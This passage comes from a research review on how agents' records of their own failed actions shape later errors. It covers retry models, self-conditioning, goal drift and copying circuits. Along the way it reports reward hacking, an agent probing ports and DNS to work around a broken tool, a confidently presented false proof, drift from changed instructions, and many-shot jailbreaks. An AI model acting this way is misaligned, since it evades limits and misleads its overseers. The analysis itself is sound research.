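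Yet deletion is what Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, recommends. Yang models a task as *T* steps that must all succeed. On the first attempt, each step fails with probability ε₀. If the attempt fails and stays in the transcript, it contaminates later attempts and raises the failure rate to ε₁. A first attempt then succeeds with probability p₀ = (1 − ε₀)^*T*, and each later one with the lower probability p₁ = (1 − ε₁)^*T*. The chance of success within *K* attempts is:

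1 − (1 − p₀)(1 − p₁)^(*K* − 1)

If the harness clears the transcript after each failure, every attempt succeeds with probability p₀, and the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − p₀)^*K*. This is always higher than the chance when the transcript is kept, but that follows directly from the assumption that earlier failures make later attempts less likely to succeed, so the proof is not evidence that they do.

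Yang's evidence comes from published results for Verdent, a coding agent that solved 76.1% of the tasks in a standard benchmark on the first attempt and 81.2% within three. If the attempts had been independent, three would have solved 98.6%. If contamination explains the whole shortfall and each task has eight steps, the failure rate per step rises from 3.4% to 23.9%, about sevenfold. The model reproduces the 81.2% almost exactly, but this isn't evidence for the model, because Yang calculated the higher failure rate, p₁, from that figure.

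Hard tasks could explain the shortfall equally well. If the agent could never solve 18.8% of the tasks and solved each of the others 94% of the time, it would solve about 76% at the first attempt and 81% within three, with no contamination. In Yang's results, two systems that started every retry afresh fell 35 and 37 percentage points short of what independent attempts would give, compared with 17 for Verdent. Yang attributes the two larger gaps to task difficulty but doesn't rule out the same explanation for Verdent, and ran no experiment comparing cleared and uncleared transcripts.

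The two studies also make different assumptions about chance. In Yang's formula, each clean retry is a new draw. With sampling, a model that has a 60% chance of writing the wrong call will repeat it on 60% of clean retries. If the model always takes the top token and nothing else has changed, it will repeat the call every time, and Verdent's success rate would stay at 76.1% however often it tried. Gumaan's result is a strong argument against clean restarts without sampling, but it doesn't show whether they help agents that sample.

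Ji (2025), in *Context Engineering for AI Agents*, recommends leaving failed actions in the transcript rather than restarting with a clean one. Based on experience with the commercial agent Manus, Ji argues that a record of failed actions makes a model less likely to repeat them. Ji gives no measurements, but the games study supports this claim for mistakes the model was likely to make.

Deleting a failed step from the transcript carries another risk if the step changed something outside it. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) reports that when the error was still present in their environment, agents did worse with a record edited to look clean than with an unedited one.

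### Model size and the missing replication

In the SmolLM2 family, the corrective gain became less negative as the models grew, from −23.9 nats at 135 million parameters to −18.6 at 360 million and −13.9 at 1.7 billion. The copying term fell by almost half while the meaning term barely changed, so the larger models copied less but made no better use of the error messages.

Gumaan bases the size trend on comparisons within model families, where the training data is more similar, but SmolLM2 is the only family in the study with more than one size. The trend is less regular across families, and Qwen3-0.6B had a much more negative gain than the slightly smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B.

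A line through all six models reaches zero at 37.6 billion parameters, but Gumaan warns against relying on this figure. It is more than 20 times the size of the largest model tested, and leaving out one model at a time gives estimates from 20 to 79 billion. The data also can't show whether, in larger models, copying would keep weakening at the same rate or error messages would begin to matter more.

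No one has replicated the negative gain in larger models. The closest study, *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026), tested open models from 3 to 70 billion parameters and found a positive corrective gain. Excluding the Gemma models, for which it wasn't calculated, the gain averaged 0.45 nats per token in the smaller group and 0.52 in the larger. Recording the failure made the failed call more likely in only about 12% of the items.

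Model size may not be the only reason the sign changed. Some of the errors Woo and colleagues used were temporary, so the failed call was the right one for the request and the model probably favoured it from the start. The games study suggests that even small models have a positive gain in such cases. Separating the two explanations would require running Gumaan's original items on the larger models.

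Larger models can even retry too rarely. After a temporary error, when repeating the call was the right response, five of six models with 7 to 35 billion parameters did so in at most 37% of cases. The sixth, Llama-3.1-8B, did so 98% of the time, but it also kept calling tools after errors that no retry could fix, such as denied permission.

Woo and colleagues found that even the instruction "Do not call any tool again." never made Llama-3.1-8B stop in 60 trials. It stopped in 41 of 60 trials when the transcript contained two of its own failed calls, and in 58 when it contained three. In Gumaan's small models, by contrast, further failures made the same call more likely.

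Deleting the failed call was harmful here too. With the standard transcript, Llama-3.3-70B correctly stopped after 95% of permanent errors. When the harness removed the failed call and its error and put a note about them in the user's earlier request, the model stopped only 2% of the time. When the harness kept them and added the same note in a new message afterwards, it stopped every time. Most of the other models behaved about the same under both methods. The note repeated the tool's name and arguments, so this did not test Gumaan's remedy of describing the failure without quoting the call.

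Agents built on larger models can still keep retrying a request that cannot succeed. Woo and colleagues gave a coding agent six tasks requiring data from a service that always refused access. The agent sent an average of 7.7 requests per task with Qwen3-8B and 3.8 with Qwen3-32B. When given a note explaining that retrying could not work, it sent one. These counts don't show whether copying caused the extra requests, since an agent might retry because it expects the service to recover.

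## Agents working from long records of their own actions

An agent's harness records every action, failed or not. After a few hundred steps, most of the prompt may be text the model wrote. If a model tends to continue whatever its prompt contains, as small models did with the single failed calls Gumaan studied, a long record should strongly influence what it does next.

This account predicts that, in long tasks, errors will become more frequent as earlier errors pile up in the record, even when every step is equally hard. Errors should continue even when feedback in the record points to a better action, and should become rarer when someone edits the earlier errors out.

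### Errors that follow earlier errors

Long tasks fail more often than short ones even when no habit is involved, because the chances of success at each step multiply, as in Yang's formula. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of making no mistakes falls to one half after ln(0.5)/ln(*p*) steps. That is about 69 steps when *p* is 99%, but only 13 or 14 when it is 95%. A low completion rate is therefore no evidence for the first prediction, which requires the success rate of individual steps to fall.

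Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured this with a task whose steps don't get harder. The prompt contains a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. Each turn names one word, and the model must look up its number, add it to the running total and reply with the new total. They scored each turn on whether the model had updated its last total correctly, even if that total was already wrong, so an early mistake didn't make every later turn count as wrong.

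All but the two smallest of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models tested got the first turn right almost every time. Accuracy on individual turns then declined. Within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs.

The growing length of the prompt could cause such a decline by itself. To separate the effect of length from that of earlier errors, the researchers rewrote the model's earlier replies so that a chosen share of the totals was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. When the record had no errors, models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect, so length hardly affected them. But their accuracy fell as the share of wrong totals rose, as it did in smaller models.

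Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. It is good evidence for the first prediction, because the steps stayed equally hard and only the record changed. The model seems to continue an error-ridden record with another error. This isn't copying in the narrow sense, because the next total is usually a new number and an induction head has little to copy. The experiment doesn't identify which circuit is responsible.

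Shortening the record helped, consistent with the third prediction. When the prompt included only the most recent turns, Gemma 3 12B stayed accurate for longer, and keeping fewer turns worked better. Older turns could be dropped because the task requires only the latest total. Asking the models to check their earlier totals worked less well. It helped the Gemma models at first, but the checks filled up their prompts, and accuracy later fell more steeply.

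Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on were unaffected, even when every earlier total was wrong. Asking models without such a mode to work step by step did not protect them. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for the difference. Reinforcement learning may have shifted the reasoning models away from continuing the text and toward answering correctly, or leaving their reasoning from earlier turns out of the prompt may help.

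Later evidence makes the second reason look important. *Contextual Drag* (2026) reports that 11 reasoning models did worse on eight kinds of task when the prompt contained a failed attempt, although the strongest models lost less. Their new solutions stayed close to the failed reasoning, usually even when the prompt labelled the attempt as incorrect. When GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its own work, its answers got worse. The reasoning models in Sinha's study had seen only the totals from earlier turns. Reasoning models may be able to ignore a list of wrong answers but still be misled by the flawed reasoning behind such answers, although the two studies also used different tasks.

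The quality of earlier text doesn't seem to affect how strongly it influences a model. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) compared models' final answers with their previous responses in long conversations and found them about as similar when the history was poor as when it was good.

Self-conditioning is harder to show in ordinary agent work. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three benchmarks and judged that something similar had happened in about 20% of the failures in GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% in WebShop (simulated online shopping) and 48% in ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). Their definition was broad and included, for example, cases where an agent misjudged its progress because of its own earlier outputs. An account of a failed run also can't show that the agent would have succeeded with a cleaner record.

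*Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* raises another objection, that experiments with injected errors have no environment outside the record. Editing the record can fix a wrong total that exists only there, but it can't undo changes an agent has made elsewhere. The third prediction should therefore hold only for mistakes confined to the record.

A record of mistakes can be useful if it includes the repairs. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined runs in which an agent had recovered from one error and later made another. The agents recovered from 76.0% of the later errors when they were of the same type as the first, and from 47.5% when they were of a different type. Some types of error are easier to fix, which would produce part of this gap even if the record had no influence. But if models repeat what their record contains, they can also repeat a successful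 repair.

### Choosing the most frequent action

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) tested the second prediction, which is about feedback, with a game in which ten buttons give different average rewards. The prompt lists each earlier press with the reward it gave, and instructs the model to collect as much reward as possible.

The researchers tested whether a model would copy its history by generating a series of random button presses, repeating the last one up to 100 times and recording what the model pressed next. They sorted the model's choices into the most frequent button, the button with the best rewards so far, and any other button. The repeated button was the best of the ten buttons only 10% of the time.

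Gemma 2 2B, the smallest of the three models, chose the most frequent button 96% of the time, even though its prompt usually contained evidence of a better choice. It became more certain as the repetitions increased. Gemma 2 27B chose the most frequent button only 14% of the time and became less certain with more repetitions.

Schmied and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to reward reasoning that led to high payoffs. For histories with up to ten repetitions, this cut the share of choices that went to the most frequent button from 70% to 35%. For histories with many repetitions, the share remained high. They suspect that the habit of favouring the most frequent button comes from pretraining, because systems trained to imitate recorded behaviour develop a similar bias.

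The 27-billion-parameter model also repeated itself, but for a different reason. In 50 presses it tried only about 65% of the buttons, and mostly pressed the best one it had found so far. It would look stuck in a transcript, but it was responding to its feedback and hadn't gathered enough of it. When the experiment started with one press of every button, the model performed almost as well as the best strategy in the comparison.

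The same model did override its own calculations, however. The researchers had it write out and apply a standard method that scores each button by its average reward, plus a bonus if it has seldom been tried. The model found the button with the highest score 87% of the time. Even when its calculation was correct, it more often pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried (58%, or 64% according to the paper's introduction) than the one its calculation had picked (21%). The habit behind this override is a preference for actions that have earned high rewards, which is more sensible than a preference for frequent ones.

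*Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (Wan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about the mechanism. It found that models attend strongly to their previous responses in a diagonal pattern, meaning that as a model writes a new response, its attention moves through the old one in step. An induction head copying a passage would produce the same pattern. In the same situation, a model also imitated itself more when its record was longer.

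Wan and colleagues used this difference to train models to prefer the response written with the shorter record, without needing to know which response had earned more reward. The training reduced imitation and improved performance across eight agent environments. The attention pattern is still only an observation of the model's internals, so it doesn't prove that those heads cause the repetition.

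### Drifting away from a goal

An agent can also continue a whole course of action after its instructions call for a different one. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had four models from 2024 manage a simulated investment fund. The system message gave the agent the goal of minimising emissions but told it to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size. After that, the agent had to buy low-emission stocks and sell the others, the opposite of what it had been doing.

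Drift scores ran from 0 to 1, where 0 meant the agent behaved as if it had pursued low emissions from the start. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of seeking profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never scored above 0 for its purchases in 240 runs, even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens. It only occasionally failed to sell all of the old stocks.

The researchers ran two more experiments to find the cause. In the first, they replaced the profit-seeking phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Drift was much lower in nearly every case, so distance from the original goal wasn't the main cause. In the second, they kept the user's messages but replaced everything the agent had written with random strings. A model that copied this pattern would write gibberish instead of trading, which counts as complete drift. Drift rose with the number of gibberish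 turns.

Models that drifted more in the main experiment also tended to be more affected by the gibberish. Most of these correlations weren't statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the result only suggestive evidence of pattern-matching. The gibberish test shows that models can copy a bad record, but it doesn't establish that they were copying when they kept the profitable stocks.

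Newer models drift much less when working from records of their own actions. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran the simulation with GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. The agents' only goal throughout was profit, but they received messages urging them to focus on emissions instead. Over 30 steps, none of the models drifted beyond minor fluctuations.

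The researchers then let each model take over from GPT-4o mini, which had already drifted. Without reasoning, Gemini and Qwen continued in the wrong direction and generally drifted further. With reasoning, Gemini and Claude usually recognised the right goal but had trouble returning to it fully. Only the two GPT-5 models consistently returned to it fully. The record came from another model, much like the scripted replies in Camassa and Shiller's conversations, so the experiment shows how a bad record can affect a model, but not how often a current agent would produce one.

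A third test used each model's record of its own actions. The agent pursued profit for 15 steps, then the researchers rewrote the system message to ask for low emissions. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept pursuing profit. Claude with reasoning and the GPT and Gemini models adopted the new goal.

Some of the drift may have come from agents misreading a vague instruction. GPT-5 mini struggled when the system message did not spell out that its budget included the stocks it already held, and did well once it did, so an agent that leaves old investments alone may have misunderstood its task. The setting also mattered. When the agents had to order a queue of patients in a simulated emergency room, all but Qwen3-235B largely recovered after taking over a drifted record. Menon and colleagues ran each trading experiment only ten times and each hospital experiment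 five times, so small differences between models mean little.

### Hundreds of hours of Pokémon

Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a far longer record. A developer built a harness that let Gemini 2.5 Pro play the video game Pokémon Blue, and the agent finished the game after 813 hours. The developer changed the harness during this run. A second run, with the harness left unchanged, took 406.5 hours.

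When the prompt grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, the Gemini 2.5 Pro agent tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans. The copying account predicts this, but Google calls the observation anecdotal. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a reasoning model, so if the observation is right, reasoning didn't fully prevent the repetition.

Other fixations in the same game had different causes. At one point a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player brings him a drink from a vending machine. In a later remake, he wants tea instead. The agent spent many hours looking for tea, which doesn't exist in the original. The wrong answer came from its training, as with the altered riddles. For the second run, the developer told the model to play as if it were new to the game, and it avoided several mistakes of this kind.

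The harness also replaced the list of actions with a summary every 100 turns and compressed the summaries again every 1,000 turns. False statements about the game sometimes got into the summaries and the list of goals, where they could take a very long time to correct. Google calls this "context poisoning". A summary removes old actions that the model might copy, but it can keep the mistaken belief behind them. A false note changes what the agent is trying to do, so acting on it doesn't override the agent's intention.

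### 847 attempts with a broken tool

The system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a harder case, a transcript from a more capable agent. The model tried 847 times to run a command that it needed to answer a simple question, but the tool returned no output.

The model tried increasingly unusual ways to get a result out. It wrote the output into file names, opened network ports, and tried to send the information through DNS requests. Its code comments described the situation as desperate, and towards the end it wrote and rewrote an apology for being unable to answer. If copying had produced these attempts, we would expect repeats of the same command or close variants of it.

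The tool's silence was also less clear feedback than an error message. It didn't show that the next method would fail too, and each new method tested a slightly different explanation for it. Gemini similarly got stuck in Pokémon on a road with no ordinary way out, and tried various methods for four hours before it thought of flying to another town, which worked. The same persistence didn't help with the broken tool, where the mistake was not stopping.

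The model may still have been copying at a more general level, since 846 attempts in the prompt are strong evidence that another attempt comes next. A single transcript can't rule this out, but replacing the record with a short, accurate list of the methods already tried would help test it. If the model then gave up sooner, the long record had been prolonging its effort. If it kept inventing new methods, its persistence probably came from training that rewards solving the task.

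The same card has an example that looks more like a loop. While trying to prove the unprovable inequality mentioned earlier, Mythos Preview settled on the trivial case in which the free variables are zero, then reworked that approach 56 times before confidently presenting an incorrect proof. Anthropic doesn't report whether the 56 versions repeated each other's wording, so the repetition could come from copying earlier attempts or from failing to find a better approach.

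### What success on long tasks implies

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that half of the time, public models now complete tasks that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours, up from about one hour in March 2025. Agents could not finish long tasks if every error made the next one more likely and nothing corrected them.

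Suppose that such a task takes an agent 1,000 actions (an invented number) and that any uncorrected mistake makes the task fail. To succeed half the time, the agent can leave only about one action in 1,400 wrong. It may make many more mistakes, but it has to notice and repair nearly all of them. An agent whose accuracy declined as steeply as that of Sinha's models without reasoning would almost never succeed.

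Agents may still have these habits despite METR's 27-hour figure. That figure comes from tasks with checkable answers, where an agent can often discover a mistake by running a test and so has a reason to change its approach. The 27 hours also measure human effort, not the length of the agent's record, which a harness may shorten during the task. The figure is for a 50% success rate, and it doesn't explain why the other half of the attempts fail.

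The record of an agent's own actions causes errors in small models, in larger models without reasoning, and in some reasoning models when the record is bad enough. There is only weak evidence that it causes many of the remaining failures in the best current agents. Most of the controlled experiments used models from 2025 or earlier and gave them records with far more errors than a current agent would probably leave uncorrected.

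### Agents that pursue the wrong goal competently

An agent can also fail by skilfully pursuing something its user didn't want. In reward hacking, for example, a model finds a way to score well without doing the task as intended. It may have to understand how the scoring works and plan several new steps to exploit it, which we wouldn't expect from a habit of repeating earlier actions or familiar phrases.

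In a mild example with no record to copy, Menon and colleagues asked agents for profit in the system message, then immediately asked for low emissions in the user message. The two GPT-5 models followed the system message in every run, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning mostly followed the user. Gemini had readily changed goals when the researchers rewrote its system message, so it could act on one, but here it seems to have given the user's request priority.

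Competence alone isn't enough to tell the two kinds of failure apart. The models that kept seeking profit after their instructions changed still chose stocks suited to making one. At the end of Arike's simulations, GPT-4o mini usually stated the wrong goal as its own, but that statement could also have been a continuation of the record.

Starting an agent on a fresh transcript tests whether it picked up a goal from its record or learned it in training. A goal from the record should disappear, while one learned in training should return in new conversations, and editing the history won't remove it.

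Both kinds of failure can also follow the same setback. Anthropic found that the same emotion readings rose during Mythos Preview's repeated failures and, in some cases, before it resorted to reward hacking. An agent that has failed many times might therefore repeat itself, try something new, or look for a way to cheat, and only the first fits the copying account.

Training an agent to resist the influence of its own record could make it harder to correct when its goal is wrong, a risk Menon and colleagues point out for agents that hold on to their goals more firmly.

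## Whether the simple circuits form a lower layer

An agent that repeats a failed call, a model that recites a saying and a model that writes "EU" all seem to fall back on habits they learned before they were trained to follow instructions. Perhaps these simple habits form a lower layer that later training covered but did not replace.

In the strongest version of the lower-layer view, copying circuits form early in pretraining, because repetition is one of the easiest regularities in text to exploit. Instruction-following comes later, from training that adjusts a network that already copies and recites. The older circuits stay active on every token. Usually they support the instructed output or contribute too little to change it, but they determine the output once a pattern has repeated often enough or a memorised answer is strong enough. This would explain how the Hermes model could conclude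 that it should answer "USA" and then answer "EU".

The idea that simple circuits form a lower layer combines three claims: the habits develop first, they run on different components from instruction-following, and they override it under pressure. The evidence for the first claim is good, but habits that develop first could still share components with later abilities or be overridden by them. Against the third claim, Llama 3.3 almost always kept to "USA", even after 50 contradicting turns. A defender could reply that 50 turns weren't enough pressure, but then the claim can't be tested until someone specifies how much is enough.

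### Layers in accounts of model psychology

The best-known layered account is *A Three-Layer Model of LLM Psychology* by the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit (2024). It describes a surface layer of near-reflexes, such as stock refusals and phrases like "That's an interesting point". The character layer below it makes responses that fit the assistant's personality much more probable than others. The predictive ground layer, at the bottom, is the machinery that learned to predict text of every kind.

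Overriding goes in both directions in this account. As a conversation develops, the character often replaces a stock response with a more thoughtful one. But the ground layer can override the character. This can happen when a user fills a very long prompt with invented dialogue in which the assistant answers harmful requests. Eventually, Kulveit writes, "Bayesian forces triumph" and the language model continues the dialogue.

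Copying circuits don't fit neatly into any of the three layers. They are quick and inflexible, like the reflexes at the surface, but they come from pretraining, which would put them in the ground layer. Kulveit describes that layer as the source of the model's raw abilities, so it is hardly a set of simple circuits. Kulveit's account therefore supports the idea that something from pretraining can overpower the trained character, but not the idea that it has to be simple.

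Kulveit bases the layered model on long interactions with language models, mainly Claude, and calls it closer to psychology than to neuroscience. He acknowledges that the boundaries between layers blur in practice and that no tools exist to verify such a model. He also warns that describing the layers may help create them, because language models are so good at completing patterns.

*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) offers a more mechanical version of this idea. It tested models on tasks resembling invented languages and suggests, "highly speculatively", that a model may correctly represent a rule and how to apply it, yet have trouble producing very implausible tokens. The frequency prior seems to have a similar effect on altered sayings, but the paper's suggestion is based on reading the models' outputs.

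In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and that later training refines one of these, the Assistant. Each training example is evidence about what sort of character would respond that way. This account leaves less room for separate layers, because it treats the Assistant more as a particular setting of the predictor than as a second mechanism on top of it.

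In their tests, Claude Opus 4.6 without the usual chat formatting continued "Please write me a poem about cats" as if it were a line in a data file, much as a base model might, so the predictor is still there. But the Assistant's training had also changed predictions outside the Assistant's own turns. In one prompt, a user was about to flip a coin to choose between a dice problem and a request for help poisoning a city's water. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the user's turn, the coin landed on the dice problem 88% of the time and on the poisoning request 1% of the time. The base model typically stayed near an even split in such tests. We wouldn't expect this bias if later training had only added a layer that shapes the Assistant's replies.

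Marks and colleagues also discuss failures that look like overrides. When a model gives strange answers to altered riddles, they attribute this to the limits of the underlying model, which may portray the Assistant badly, as an author may write a clever character who makes the author's own mistakes. They apply the same explanation to Claude Haiku 4.5's answer when asked whether 3 + 5 = 8. Its reasoning confirmed the sum, but its reply first called the sum incorrect and then corrected itself. They note that the model has a strong bias towards "No" on such questions, and guess that it was trying to combine two inconsistent versions of the Assistant, one that suspects a trick question and one that knows arithmetic.

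In the layered account, the "No" was a reflex that came out before the model had settled on an answer. Nothing in the transcript favours one description over the other. The persona account is also hard to test with overrides, because almost any failure can be explained as a bad portrayal of the persona.

### Separate routes for copying words and meanings

Switching components off gives better evidence for separate mechanisms. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that copy whole words as units, in addition to induction heads, which copy one token at a time.

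Their method uses words that models split into several tokens, such as "waxwing", which becomes "w", "ax" and "wing". A prompt contains a string of random tokens followed by "waxwing", then the same string again, so "waxwing" should come next. The researchers record each head's output at the end of the second string and insert it into a prompt with a different first half, which leaves nothing to copy. If the inserted output makes "ax" more probable after "w", the head was probably carrying the whole word. A similar test with random tokens finds the heads that carry only the next token.

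In four models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters, the heads that did best on one test were mostly not those that did best on the other. The researchers then switched off each group in Llama-2-7B:

| Heads switched off | Copying random tokens | Copying English words | Translation, synonyms and antonyms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Token-copying heads | Fails | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Concept-copying heads | Unaffected | Unaffected | Gets worse |

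A model can copy English words by either route, so it can still copy them when one route is ablated. With 32 token-copying heads turned off, Llama-2-7B paraphrased a sentence it would otherwise have copied exactly, and Llama-3-8B rewrote a Python loop as a single equivalent line.

Each ablation spares what the other damages, so the two routes must be at least partly separate. But both are forms of copying, and both exist in base models. The layered picture requires a separation between habit and instruction, whereas the experiment separates copying words from copying meanings. The concept heads also seem to carry meanings in a form that doesn't depend on the language. In Camassa and Shiller's translation test, they would be equally useful for the Russian the user asked for and the French in the scripted replies, so something else would have to choose the language.

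The boundary between token heads and concept heads isn't sharp. The results of switching off token heads were less clear in Pythia. One of Llama-2-7B's strongest token-copying heads also attended to the ends of words, as concept heads do. In OLMo-2-7B, some of the top concept heads had been good at copying tokens earlier in training.

A prompt can also mislead a model without involving the standard copying circuit. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) identified ten heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that help carry a user's stated opinion into the model's answer. None of them was among the seven heads in the model that passed both tests for an induction head, matching and copying. The main heads involved don't copy random tokens at all, even though a model that echoes a user's wrong answer appears to be copying.

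### A model with its own copying component

Engineers can also build the separation in. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, added a second output component to transformers of up to 1.7 billion parameters. This component points at positions in the prompt and proposes the tokens it finds there. A gate, λ, which the model sets afresh for each token, mixes its probabilities with those of the ordinary output component:

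P(token) = (1 − λ) × P_ordinary(token) + λ × P_copy(token)

Mixing the probabilities this way means the copying component can add at most λ, the value of the gate, to a word's probability. Suppose the ordinary component gives "green" 95% and "blue" 5%, while the copying component puts everything on "blue". With λ at 0.2, "blue" gets 0.8 × 5% + 20% = 24%, and "green" still wins. There is no such cap when copying heads add to the logits, as in an ordinary transformer. But in this example "blue" overtakes "green" once λ exceeds about 0.47, and a model that learned the gate from ordinary text might well set λ that high in a repetitive prompt.

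With the new component, the 1.7-billion-parameter models had 4 induction heads on a test with 128 tokens, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models of the same size. The models with the component also copied random sequences better. So when a model is trained with a dedicated component for copying, much of the copying moves there. This shows that copying can be separate, but it doesn't show that copying is separate in models without such a component.

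After fine-tuning, the new models scored 1.2 to 1.8 points higher on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. Godey and Artzi attribute the benefits mostly to fixing a training problem, since an ordinary output component loses most of the learning signal on its way back into the network and the new one provides a second path. The models also got better at predicting tokens they didn't copy. The higher scores are therefore weak evidence that handling copying separately helps a model obey, especially since IFEval doesn't set an instruction against a repeated pattern. Running the "USA" and "EU" conversations on these models would be more informative, because a researcher could read the gate directly and see how far it opens after each "EU".

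### Heads that change their function

If the simple circuits form a lower layer, they should form first and stay in place as later abilities develop on top of them. Yin and Steinhardt tracked attention heads at eight points in the training of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at about step 16,000, which supports the claim that the simple circuits form first.

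Many of the strongest function-vector heads started out as induction heads. Their induction scores rose along with those of other heads, then declined as they took on the new function. Yin and Steinhardt never saw a function-vector head turn into an induction head. In the heads that changed, the newer circuit replaced the older one, so the older one doesn't remain as a lower layer. This happened during pretraining, so the boundary between simple and abstract mechanisms doesn't coincide with the boundary between pretraining and instruction tuning.

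Yin and Steinhardt consider two explanations. Induction heads may be an early version of function-vector heads, a simple solution that a model abandons once it finds a better one. Alternatively, function-vector heads may do induction plus something else, and their induction scores fall only because their attention is now divided. The first explanation does not easily account for function-vector heads that never had high induction scores. Yin and Steinhardt's ablations are evidence against the second, because function-vector heads with low induction scores still mattered greatly. As future work, they suggest removing the induction heads during training to see whether function-vector heads still form, which would help to decide between the explanations.

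The categories also overlap. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes "symbolic induction heads", which continue an abstract pattern, such as A-B-A, rather than repeat particular words. These heads sit in the middle layers and attend mainly to the last item of each example, as function-vector heads do. The paper concludes that their outputs can count as function vectors, which would mean that one head both completes a pattern and represents a task.

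*Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) reports that a head's role can change from one prompt to the next. Earlier researchers had divided heads into "memory heads", which promote facts learned in training, and "context heads", which promote what the prompt says. Li and colleagues tested this division on a small Gemma model using false statements about capital cities. Some prompts contained a single false sentence, and others a paragraph of supporting detail. The table shows how switching off each of four influential heads changed the probability of the false answer, in percentage points.

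| Head | After one false sentence | After a false paragraph |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Layer 8, head 0 | +18 | +4 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +16 | +8 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +13 | −17 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +11 | −13 |

All four heads suppressed the false answer after a single sentence, but two of them promoted it after a paragraph. A researcher who had labelled the heads using single-sentence prompts would have switched off the wrong ones for paragraph-length prompts.

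The benefits of switching off individual attention heads didn't simply add up. After a false paragraph, the model gave the true capital a probability of 0.03. Switching off the head whose removal helped most raised this to 0.12, and switching off the top three raised it to 0.24, but switching off the top ten raised it to only 0.14. Li and colleagues suggest that changing early heads alters the input to later ones, so the later heads no longer behave as they did when tested alone.

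None of these prompts asked the model to prefer either source, so the results concern memory and context, not instructions. They are still evidence against the idea that a fixed set of components forms a lower layer. But some of the heads that cause entrainment are the same across different kinds of fact, so the division between layers may be clearer for some habits than for others.

### An instruction that works like a switch

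An instruction can compete with a habit in the final sum of scores. Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) found good evidence in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* that it can also act earlier, by changing what later layers retrieve.

In one experiment, researchers gave models a false statement, such as "The capital of France is London", followed by either "Ignore the context" or "Only listen to the context" and then a question about the capital. A model scored a point only if it answered "Paris" when told to ignore the context and "London" when told to listen to it. After fine-tuning on similar items, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did this about 90% of the time.

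They then took attention outputs from a run with one instruction and inserted them into a run with the other. Replacing the outputs of layers 12 to 16 switched the answer, but "London" didn't become probable inside the model until after layer 24. This suggests that the earlier layers recorded which source to use and the later ones retrieved the answer from it.

To find the record, the researchers searched the running sum after layer 16 for a single direction, *u*, that carried the choice. They could then set it by hand:

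*h*′ = *h* − (*u* · *h*)*u* + *cu*

Here *h* is the model's vector at the last token. The formula replaces the component of *h* along *u* with a chosen amount, *c*. With *c* at 6 the model tends to answer from the context, and with *c* at −6 from memory. With no instruction in the prompt, setting *c* alone led the model to answer both versions of a question correctly 83% of the time, compared with 95% when it had the instructions.

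The direction also worked in models without the fine-tuning. The ordinary instruction-tuned Llama reached 73%, far above its result with written instructions. In the base model, the direction worked very well with ten examples in the prompt but failed completely without them. The choice between context and memory therefore seems to exist before instruction tuning, and later training teaches the model to set it.

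That explains some overrides differently. The ordinary Llama had a working switch, but the instruction often failed to move it far enough. Across versions of the model, success correlated at 0.91 with how far apart the two instructions pushed the switch's value. An outside observer who saw the model ignore "Ignore the context" might wrongly conclude that an old circuit had overpowered a newer one.

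Minder and colleagues found similar directions in Gemma-2 9B and Mistral 7B. Their switch controls which of two sources the model takes a fact from. It works best when the model can copy the answer directly from the context, and they leave open whether it affects instruction-following more generally. No one has shown that following an instruction such as "answer in Russian, whatever language the earlier replies used" depends on a similar switch.

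### Conflicting instructions and an early decision

If a lower layer interrupted a decision the model had already made, we might expect the right choice to appear inside the model and then disappear. Halawi and colleagues saw roughly this with false labels in GPT-J. *Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025) examined a conflict between two instructions and found a different pattern.

The prompts gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct incompatible demands. For instance, the system message required at least ten sentences and the user's message fewer than five. In other versions, both demands came from the user, but one had the backing of a chief executive, a scientific journal or a large majority of professionals. Zeng trained probes to predict which demand the reply would follow, using the model's internal vectors from before it had written a word. The probes did well from the early layers, and their accuracy levelled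 off at around layer 10 of 32.

So a probe could largely predict the outcome early, but this doesn't quite show that the model had computed it by then. For some kinds of demand, the outcome may usually favour the user, and a probe could then do well just by recognising the kind of demand.

Zeng also measured how much each demand's words contributed to the logit of the reply's first token, and counted the conflict as detected when one demand raised that logit and the other lowered it.

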